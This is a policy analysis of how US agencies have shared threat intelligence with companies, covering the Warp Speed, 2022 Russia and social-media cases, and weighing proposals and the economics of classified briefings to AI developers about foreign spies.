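The agencies also provided several kinds of protection at once. The military's account, DVIDS's *Operation Warp Speed security team guards virus-fighting effort*, describes screening participants before shipments, tracking the shipments, and working inside the manufacturing process to keep raw materials safe. The same team worked with CISA and the FBI to tell companies what hackers might try. Even with a count of every theft the operation prevented, it would be hard to tell which ones a classified briefing had stopped. The officials'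 published descriptions cover the help they gave but don't list attacks it defeated.

### Banks and utilities, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and American officials expected it to retaliate against sanctions by hacking American companies. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote publicly to an association of company directors. Her agency asked executives to report suspicious events more readily and to give their security chiefs more authority. By 4 March large banks were watching their networks more closely and practising for attacks, according to Fortune (2022).

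The classified briefings that officials have described on the record took place about two weeks later. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said that the administration held them as soon as it had intelligence suggesting a possible cyberattack, according to HSToday. Agencies including the Energy Department and the Treasury briefed hundreds of companies at classified and unclassified sessions, according to CyberScoop's *White House issues call to action in light of new intelligence*. Within days, on 21 March, President Biden warned the public that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks.

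The officials moved quickly but had little detail to give. According to Connecticut Public (2022), Neuberger said they had seen Russian "preparatory activity" but did not see a specific attack coming. Fortune (2022) quoted her telling reporters that officials had shared information about the activity "in a classified context" with companies they thought might be affected. Some utilities may have learned which equipment the Russians were studying, but the public does not know because Neuberger did not describe the activity to reporters.

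Officials publicly gave companies ordinary advice, telling them to require a second proof of identity at login, fix known flaws, back up their data and rehearse for an attack. A bank that had already done all this would have learned little it could use from a classified briefing, but a utility that hadn't might have moved faster after one, since a manager asking for money could tell the board that the government was worried. Neuberger complained that hackers kept breaking in through flaws for which fixes already existed, so some companies had evidently failed to act on public information.

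According to Morrison Foerster (2022), by the end of March no attack on American infrastructure had matched the worst intrusions of 2021. In June, *'Don't get too comfortable,' national security expert Clint Watts warns CFOs* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) still described the relative calm as surprising. The warnings may have helped, but Russia may also have feared retaliation, kept its best hackers busy in Ukraine, or never planned a large attack on American companies. Neuberger had said there was "no certainty" of such an attack. The March briefings also can't explain the banks' first precautions, which came earlier.

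The government published more detail about older attacks. A few days after Biden's warning, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment that had been sealed since August 2021. It accused four Russian government employees of hacking energy companies and other targets in 135 countries between 2012 and 2017. A utility could learn about Russian methods from the indictment, but the hacking it described had ended more than four years earlier.

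### Social media companies and foreign influence

The FBI's warnings to social media companies were much more specific and were later challenged in court. FBI officials met regularly with the companies from at least the 2020 election, according to the federal appeals court decision *State of Missouri v. Biden* (Fifth Circuit, 2023). Before the 2022 congressional elections, they warned about "hack and dump" operations, in which hackers working for a foreign state steal documents and spread them online. They also told the companies about the activities and locations of Russian troll farms, which are groups of people paid to post under false identities.

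The FBI apparently learned this from continuing investigations. The court's account of the meetings does not mention classified information, so it does not show that anyone at the companies needed a clearance. Company staff could use the tips immediately by searching for the accounts and closing them. Some companies also changed their terms of service so they could deal with content tied to hacking.

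#### The arguments about pressure

Before elections, the FBI set up command posts that flagged content from Americans as well as foreign threats. Some of the Americans' posts gave the wrong voting hours, for example. Companies removed about half of the flagged posts. CISA forwarded complaints from local election officials and told companies whether certain claims about elections were true. White House officials separately pressed the companies about Covid vaccines, and one asked for a post to be removed "ASAP".

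In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued, and five individuals joined them. They argued that officials had used private messages and legal threats to make the companies censor lawful speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The officials replied that they had only pointed out posts that broke the companies' own rules, that governments are allowed to express opinions, and that the companies remained free to disagree.

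The Fifth Circuit mostly sided with the plaintiffs on the White House, the FBI, CISA and two health bodies. In a passage quoted by the Missouri Attorney General, the judges found that the FBI had likely coerced the companies, because it had gone beyond sharing information and urged them to take posts down. But the court lifted the order against State Department officials, who had taught the companies about the "tools and techniques" of foreign propagandists and had generally not flagged particular posts.

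That distinction helps officials stay out of trouble, but it would make some warnings less useful. A company that knows how Russian troll farms behave still has to find their accounts. A list of accounts from an official saves the company weeks of work, but it also looks very much like a request to close them.

The removal rate supports either side. Companies left up about half of the flagged posts, which suggests that they felt free to refuse. But if they would have left up most of the removed posts had the FBI not flagged them, the FBI had a great deal of influence over what Americans could read.

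On 26 June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the decision without settling the argument. Six justices held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown a substantial risk that an official's actions would soon lead a company to restrict one of them. The majority noted that the companies had their own reasons to moderate posts and had restricted the plaintiffs' Covid content before the disputed messages began. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for the companies' rules on hacked material, but Twitter had acted against him under its rule on private intimate images.

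For the same reason, it is hard to credit the FBI with successes. If a company closed a Russian account the day after a tip, it might have been about to close it anyway. If the company later removed fewer Russian posts, that would not prove the tip worked either, since the Russians might have become better at hiding.

Defenders of the warnings stressed that companies can't see the intelligence that spy agencies collect. A moderator can tell that an account posts about American politics all day but usually can't tell who is paying for it. Nora Benavidez of Free Press, a media advocacy group, argued that officials should be able to give platforms factual information, especially about foreign interference and national security. After the ruling, Homeland Security could keep flagging posts it suspected came from foreign agents, Fritze and Fung reported for CNN.

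Critics stressed the power of the people sending the messages. A company may find it hard to treat an FBI request as just an opinion, and a White House official had talked publicly about reviewing the companies' legal liability. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the White House's campaign against Facebook had "all the hallmarks of coercion", as quoted by the National Constitution Center. FIRE, a free speech group, complained that the Court had avoided the question of government pressure. The critics have a good case about the White House's messages, but a weaker one when the FBI names a troll farm and lets the company decide what to do. Even then, someone would have to check that the FBI had named the right people.

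Vague tips are also risky, because a moderator who has heard that foreign hackers may leak documents, but not which documents, might suppress a genuine leak. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* cites the blocking of stories about the laptop of Hunter Biden, the former president's son, as an example of censorship, but does not link the blocking to a particular FBI warning.

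#### The 2026 settlement

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The consent decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA from threatening to punish social media companies unless they remove or suppress protected speech. It also forbids them to "unilaterally direct or veto" the companies' decisions about content. It doesn't stop CISA from telling a platform that an account belongs to a Russian agency, and it doesn't bind the FBI. But a cautious CISA lawyer might still advise staff to say nothing, because officials rarely get into trouble for withholding a warning and Louisiana can enforce the decree.

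Most warnings to AI companies would not raise this problem, because blocking a hacker's server doesn't silence anyone. But if the FBI asked OpenAI to close the accounts of people it suspected of using ChatGPT to write Russian propaganda, and some of them turned out to be American activists, the activists could make much the same complaint. The decree covers only social media companies, so the activists would have to rely on the First Amendment itself, and *Murthy* suggests they would struggle to prove that OpenAI closed their accounts because of the FBI.

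### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Speed | How specific | Could the recipients act? | Made public later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2010 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, it ran the systems under attack | No |
| China briefings, 2018–19 | Spread over two years | Methods and industries | Yes, on investments and partnerships | The general message, in 2021 |
| Vaccine developers, 2020 | Officials chose whom to protect in early March | Not public | Yes, some with help from assigned CISA staff | Only a general description of the help |
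| Banks and utilities, 2022 | About a week | No known target or date | Yes, mostly with routine precautions | The general warning, within days |
| Social media, from about 2020 | Before elections, at regular meetings | Troll farms and particular posts | Yes, at once | Yes, through a lawsuit |

In 2022 officials warned hundreds of companies about Russia in roughly a week, while GAO heard of an FBI briefing that came about five months after the FBI identified the threat. Officials can prepare one broad message quickly because it doesn't reveal much about any source. A warning about one company's engineer would need more careful checking, and the agencies that own the intelligence might object to more of it. A tip about someone like Reece would therefore probably take longer to reach an AI company than the 2022 warnings did.

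Officials mostly briefed senior executives, who can turn down an investor or pay for security repairs but don't usually read server logs. The vaccine programme had the most promising arrangement because it offered both briefings and CISA employees who could help individual companies. An agency could do the same for a few AI companies, though it would have to spare the staff.

The social media case is also the closest parallel to a warning about an insider, although it concerned posts rather than spies. In both cases, the government gives a company information about a person, the company acts on it, and the person may never learn why.

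Outsiders also learned far more about the social media warnings than about the others. EPIC asked for the NSA's records on Google and could not find out whether they existed. Louisiana and Missouri obtained more than 20,000 pages, according to Louisiana's attorney general, because a judge let them demand evidence for their lawsuit. The plaintiffs knew their posts had disappeared and could guess that officials were involved. By contrast, an engineer who loses access to his company's model weights after a classified warning may think his manager has reorganised the team.

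## The case for wider sharing, the objections and the proposed designs

Anyone who wants the government to share much more classified threat intelligence with AI companies has to believe four things:

1. Agencies hold information that would help the companies protect themselves.
2. The companies don't already have it.
3. Cleared employees can do something with it.
4. The benefit is greater than the harm if the information leaks.

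If any of these four claims is false, a large sharing programme would waste effort or do damage. Even if all four are true, it would disadvantage some people who are never briefed, such as foreign employees and smaller competitors.

### Information that companies lack

Agencies may know less than companies imagine. What they learn depends on what they look for, and NSPM-11 directs them to prioritise foreign AI rather than plots against American developers. Much of their September 2026 advisory on distillation repeated what Anthropic had published in February. A policy brief on sharing classified cyber warnings with industry, summarised by HSToday, recommends addressing this lack of intelligence first. The government would begin targeted collection on cyber threats to critical infrastructure, then work out how to distribute the results.

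Still, an agency with even one good source is worth listening to. No company could have an informant inside the foreign service that employs Reece, the false investor who took the engineer Vogel to dinner. This supports a channel for occasional important warnings, but it doesn't show that agencies have enough intelligence to fill a weekly briefing.

The second premise depends on what a company already knows. Dykstra, Gordon and colleagues (2023), one of whom worked at the NSA, modelled what an organisation gains from threat intelligence shared by the US government. In their model, the gain is closely tied to the gap between the threat level the intelligence indicates and the level the organisation had assumed. OpenAI has been banning suspected distillers since early 2025, so one more report that Chinese laboratories are copying its models would change little. A report about Reece would change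 a good deal if OpenAI's managers believed that nobody was trying to recruit their engineers.

Companies say they want more sharing. *The Elite Eight*, a Center for AI Policy paper, quotes Google's call for "expanded threat sharing with industry". Google gives up nothing by asking, so its request is weak evidence of how useful the information would be. A speaker quoted by Federal Times doubted that secret technical indicators were the "best selling point" of the government, and thought the government could offer more on who the attackers are and what they want.

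The older programmes weaken the third premise most. Defence contractors had plenty of cleared staff but received hardly any classified indicators, and a cleared manager like Moss can't tell an uncleared head of security like Pryce what she has heard. A supporter of wider sharing can point to the list of nuclear risk indicators that the Energy Department's weapons agency wrote for Anthropic, which uncleared engineers turned into software. So the premise is true when the person who controls access at the company has a clearance, or when an official has written a version of the intelligence that doesn't require one.

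### Telling secrets to a company that may have a spy in it

AI companies want warnings because foreign intelligence services are trying to infiltrate them, and some may have succeeded. If a company already employs a spy, the spy's handlers could learn from a briefing what the US government knows and perhaps how it found out.

Some of the evidence for this objection comes from the companies' supporters. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino write that most leading AI companies are vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, published in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar judgment and adds that even developing the option to protect some model weights from state hackers could take years. Both documents conclude that the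 government should help. An intelligence officer with an informant to protect could use the same evidence to argue against sharing intelligence with the companies, because the weak security that makes a company need warnings also makes it more likely that the warnings will be stolen.

The way the FBI gives the briefing can reduce this risk. Moss heard the warning at the FBI's office, so a spy who later got into her email would find no trace of it. The Secret version she heard doesn't mention an informant, so even if she were the spy, she could pass on only that the Americans had noticed Reece. Foreign services also target defence contractors, and the government still gives those contractors secrets.

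But a spy can also learn from what a company does. If the company cut off Vogel's whole team the morning after Moss visited the FBI, a colleague working for the same foreign service would notice. A recorder like the one employees found in a room at OpenAI might also capture executives discussing a warning. This objection is a good reason to limit the first briefings to a few people and a few facts. It would justify refusing all briefings only if agencies could not tell which companies were safer, and the NSA could learn a good deal about that by inspecting companies that agreed to it.

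### Competitors, foreign staff and independence

Sharing secrets with some companies gives them an advantage over others. This matters little when the secret is Reece's name, which is useful only to the firm he has approached. It matters more when a briefing describes how a Chinese laboratory trains its models, since an American company could use that to improve its own, and most when officials choose the recipients without a published standard. Executive Order 14409 lets companies release powerful models early to "trusted partners". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, there are no established criteria for trusted partner status, so nobody can properly judge whether a firm deserves it. The proposed remedy is for the government's standards institute to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA.

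Published criteria would help with briefings too. An agency could promise to warn a company of any size if it believes a foreign intelligence service is targeting it, and to send an unclassified version of the warning to all other companies within a fixed time. Large firms would still hear more, since spies target them more and they employ more people with security clearances. But a small developer could at least see the rule and complain if an official broke it.

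Foreign employees have a stronger complaint, because the harm is personal and they can't respond to it. Once a company receives warnings about spies, its managers may start looking for one among the Chinese or Iranian engineers. Hersman, who supports much wider sharing, writes that spreading sensitive information widely within AI companies is neither realistic nor appropriate, "especially where non-U.S. citizens are present". That is a fair description of the clearance rules, under which a small group of Americans at many companies would hold secrets about colleagues who may not know the secrets exist.

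Applying new checks to everyone would reduce the unfairness, and agencies could refuse to send warnings that name a country but no person or method. Some unfairness would remain, because an agency can also be wrong about a named person.

A company may also worry about its independence. After a year of useful briefings, its managers might hesitate to refuse an agency's request, criticise the administration or fight a contract dispute as Anthropic did in 2026. Customers abroad might wonder what the company gives in return. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes information sharing as an ongoing, mostly proactive exchange, and warns against confusing it with mechanisms that carry different obligations. A company will report less if it thinks its reports to a sharing body might become evidence in an investigation.

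The opposite worry is that officials will become too friendly with the companies. RAND sketches four ways to get AI developers to improve their security. In three, the government, a programme for federal suppliers, or an industry consortium enforces or certifies a standard. In the fourth, the companies regulate themselves and the government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise. The companies would prefer the fourth, and an agency that has spent years building a relationship with five of them might prefer it too, for reasons unrelated to security.

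### Declassifying more instead

One response to all these problems is to stop granting clearances and publish more. If the NSA released an address or a description of a recruiting method, both Pryce and a start-up could use it, no foreign engineer would be excluded, and no company would owe anybody a favour. The company representative who told GAO that classified access had no value held roughly this view.

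Publishing works best for information that is going stale or that many victims have already seen. It fails when attackers can read the advice and adapt, as with the September suggestion that companies quietly give distillers worse answers. It also fails for information about one person; the FBI could not reasonably publish Vogel's name, for example. CSET accepts that some intelligence would reveal sources or methods, and suggests that agencies instead share what they have learned from running facilities at various levels of cybersecurity. OpenAI's employees complained for years about loose access to its code, so this advice would have helped the company at least as much as a briefing on Chinese hackers.

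Hersman wants classified reports to drop to a lower classification after a set time, so that companies can share them with more of their staff. But information about hostile servers may lose its value before then.

### The economics of sharing security information

Economists have mostly studied companies that share with each other, but the results also apply to a government that wants companies to share information as well as receive it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) sets out the basic model, in which two firms each protect one valuable set of information. Firm 1 loses *L* if someone breaks in. It chooses its security spending, *x*, to minimize its expected loss plus that spending, *P* × *L* + *x*, where *P* is the probability of a break-in. It stops spending when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

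Now firm 2 shares some of what it has learned from its security spending. In the simplest version of the model, the information from a dollar of firm 2's spending, once shared, protects firm 1 as well as a dollar of firm 1's own spending. If each firm would spend 100 alone and each shares half of what it learns, firm 1 needs to spend only 100 minus half of what firm 2 spends, and the same is true of firm 2. Each ends up spending about 67 and getting another 33 of protection from its partner, so it is as safe as before and spends a third less.

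In other versions, security can rise or fall. Gordon and colleagues give a formula in which a partner's spending multiplies the effect of one's own. With a loss of 100 and each firm sharing three-quarters, spending falls from 9 to 4 and the chance of a break-in falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. In another of their examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the extra risk costs. The government might not be better off if it cares about keeping model weights out of China and not about the company's budget.

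This suggests that government warnings could lead companies to spend less on finding attacks themselves. OpenAI, for example, might reasonably do so if it came to trust that the NSA would tell it about any serious attack. It would then be worse off if the NSA's warnings turned out to be rare or late, as older programmes suggest they might. But a warning can also lead a company to spend more, by convincing managers that a threat they had ignored is real.

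The results above assume that somebody enforces sharing. The model's other main result is that when each firm chooses how much to share, the only stable outcome is that both share nothing. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can cut its own spending and then has less to share in return, so each firm does better by receiving information without sharing any. Even with enforced sharing, both firms spend less than would be best for the two together, because neither counts the benefit to the other.

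Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the break-ins that other members suffer, and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved well. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the resulting break-ins. Someone would have to verify what each break-in cost, which is hard for stolen customer records and would be close to impossible for a training method that an employee memorized and took with him.

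Legislators have considered requiring companies to share information about attacks. In 2015 some industry leaders favored such a law, while other experts preferred a voluntary system because it would cost businesses and taxpayers less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. The government could also use its own information as an incentive. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers* lists access to government information that isn't available elsewhere among the reasons firms join sharing bodies. An agency could therefore reserve its best briefings for companies that report what they see. This would reduce free riding, but it would conflict with the promise to warn any company under attack. Companies know that no decent official would withhold such a warning because they had shared too little, which would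 weaken the incentive.

The models rely on simplifying assumptions. Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a break-in, which is doubtful for AI companies that compete for the same customers. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) examines how competition affects the decision to share. *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017), a survey of this literature, found that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial and that tests against real data are often missing. The models are better for explaining why members of a sharing body might stop contributing than for predicting how many thefts the body would prevent.

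### An invented example: five companies and one secret

The following numbers are invented. An agency has a classified warning that would be worth 100 to each of five AI companies if that company acts on it. If the warning leaks, the agency loses a source worth 400. Each company that receives the warning in secret has a 2 percent chance of leaking it. If the agency publishes the warning instead, there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign intelligence service works out where it came from.

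If the agency tells all five in secret, the chance that at least one leaks is about 9.6 percent (one minus 0.98 multiplied by itself five times), so the expected loss is about 38. If each company has an even chance of acting, the expected gain is 250. Sharing is then worth about 212. The results for other assumptions are:

| How the agency shares | Chance that each company acts | Net value if exposure costs 400 | Net value if exposure costs 1,000 |
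|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | One half | 212 | 154 |
| Classified | One tenth | 12 | −46 |
| Published | One half | 50 | −250 |

The fall from 212 to 12 is due entirely to the companies being less able to act. All five still received the warning, and the risk to the source was the same. If an agency clears five people who can't persuade anyone to change a setting, it takes nearly all the risk for very little benefit. With the more valuable source, the agency would have done better not to share the warning.

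Each extra recipient adds a little under 8 to the expected loss when the source is worth 400, and a little under 20 when it is worth 1,000. So telling a company is worthwhile only if its chance of acting is above roughly 8 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. With the more valuable source, telling two companies that each have a 90 percent chance of acting produces a net gain of about 140, while telling five that each have a 10 percent chance produces a net loss.

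Publishing can still be the better choice. If secrecy is why only a tenth of companies act, and half would act on a published warning, publishing is worth 50 and briefing 12 when the source is worth 400. When the source is worth 1,000, both choices have a negative value, and the agency should work on a tear line instead.

Suppose instead that one of the five companies has a spy in it, giving it a 30 percent chance of leaking. If the source is worth 400, briefing all five companies is worth about 108, and briefing only the other four is worth about 169. The agency should leave the fifth out, even though it may need the warning most.

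All of these sums add the companies' gains to the agency's losses, but nobody in the agency does that. Its officials would bear the expected loss of 38 and receive none of the 250. If they behave like the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model, they will share too little unless somebody above them orders them to share more. NSPM-11 says that partnerships "may" include threat intelligence, which does not change that incentive.

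### Four American proposals

In a July 2026 article, Hersman proposes the most ambitious design, a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where officials and AI companies would exchange classified information. She would staff it with a small core of cleared experts, limited to US citizens, and use one-time read-ins for the most sensitive subjects and tear lines for everyone else. The centre would have its own secure rooms and classified computers, and could test models on those computers. Company staff could work there on rotation or as liaison officers, and the companies would help govern it.

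She deals with the independence objection more thoroughly than the others do. Firewalls would stop officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and companies that contribute in good faith would have legal protection. Companies would share suspicious patterns, risky prompts and evidence of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The centre could combine the companies' anonymised data itself, so that competitors wouldn't risk breaking antitrust law by exchanging it directly. Export control law is another obstacle, because a company can face penalties for passing on a dangerous technical finding.

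Hersman's centre would deal mainly with misuse of AI, starting with biological weapons, and would help Anthropic recognise a customer working on a pathogen. It would help much less with Reece. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses intelligence from many agencies. She wants her centre kept apart from domestic law enforcement and from foreign intelligence collection, but a spy in a company's offices is a matter for the FBI, so a report about him would need an exception to that separation. She lists the choice of where to house the centre among the tasks for its first day.

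Rosen and Covino wrote their memo while the White House was still weighing what to do about Anthropic's Mythos model. They propose that ODNI, rather than a new institution, combine information on AI risks. ODNI would collect the classified intelligence, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would contribute what it learns from the companies. ODNI would then send warnings to federal agencies and industry through channels "at appropriate classification levels". The memo does not specify who at a company would hold the clearances.

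The memo does describe cleared people in a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts whom the government could call up as temporary employees in a crisis. The corps would give officials better technical advice, but it wouldn't necessarily warn companies, since the experts couldn't tell their employers what they learned during a call-up. The memo deals best with the fear that companies have been penetrated. It asks the NSA's AI Security Center to extend its voluntary help with detecting threats to AI developers and data centres, and calls for technical standards for high-security data centres. An agency that had helped secure a company would have more reason to trust it with secrets.

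CSET proposes the lightest arrangement, which it describes as a set of low-cost measures using mostly existing powers. Sharing would go through existing bodies, such as the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA partnership with industry that has already run exercises on AI incidents, and the Frontier Model Forum, which could act as a single point of contact for the security agencies. An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center is a more ambitious option. CSET doesn't propose a new group of cleared employees. Its arrangement meets the declassification objection best, because much of what it would share needs no secrecy. But the forum had only six members when CSET published the post, so a start-up outside it might receive nothing.

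The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supports the AI sharing centre that the Trump administration announced in July 2025 and wants AI companies to join it. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues that AI firms have little experience working with government and that the centre would let them build relationships before a crisis. Industry usually leads such centres and membership is voluntary, which protects the companies' independence. The centres can also admit firms of any size. The recommendation doesn't mention clearances, so the centre would mostly carry unclassified information, as CISA's automated feed has done with mixed results.

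CNAS focuses more on what companies tell the government than on what the government tells them. It wants officials to plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and to create a review board for AI incidents with the power to demand documents. Company lawyers might advise silence in the sharing centre if the board could later ask for everything said there. CNAS's plan for the Commerce Department's testing centre also includes about $3.4 million for ten liaison staff to deal with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. If these staff knew whom to call at each AI company, they might improve warnings more than a new building would.

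### Canada's 2024 law

Canada's Parliament passed the Countering Foreign Interference Act in June 2024, amending the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). That law had mostly limited CSIS to sharing intelligence within government and with the police. CSIS may now give information to people and organisations outside the federal government to build their resilience against threats to Canada's security.

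Under this law, CSIS can share only information it has already given to a federal department that has a use for it. CSIS must leave out personal information about Canadian citizens and permanent residents, except for the person it is talking to, and it must not name other Canadian organisations. If Vogel were a permanent resident working in Toronto, CSIS could use this power to tell his employer that false investors were approaching engineers, but not to name him. It could also warn Vogel himself.

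Withholding names protects employees better than the American rules do, because a manager can't act against someone whose name he hasn't heard. It also leaves out the most valuable part of a warning about an insider. Canadian law doesn't create a class of cleared company staff or require CSIS to warn anyone, so a Canadian company has no more right to a briefing than an American one.

The five designs compare as follows:

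| Design | Who would be cleared | Who would host it | Objection it meets best | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A small core of US citizens, plus one-time read-ins | Undecided | Loss of independence | Built for misuse of models more than for spies |
| Rosen and Covino | A reserve of experts; company recipients unspecified | ODNI, with the Commerce Department's testing centre | Penetrated companies | Reservists can't take warnings home |
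| CSET | Nobody new | Existing bodies, possibly a new sharing centre | Too much secrecy | Small developers may be outside them |
| CNAS | Not addressed for the sharing centre | Homeland Security sets it up, industry usually leads | Unfair advantage for large firms | Mostly unclassified, and a later duty to disclose could discourage candour |
| Canadian law | Nobody new | CSIS | Suspicion of employees | Can't name the insider |

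Hersman's design comes closest to giving companies regular classified warnings, and it would also take the longest to build. None of the five designs specifies who inside a company must be able to act on a warning. An agency could settle this with little effort by asking each company, before the first briefing, to name a cleared person who can suspend an account the same day, and by briefing only the companies that can name one.
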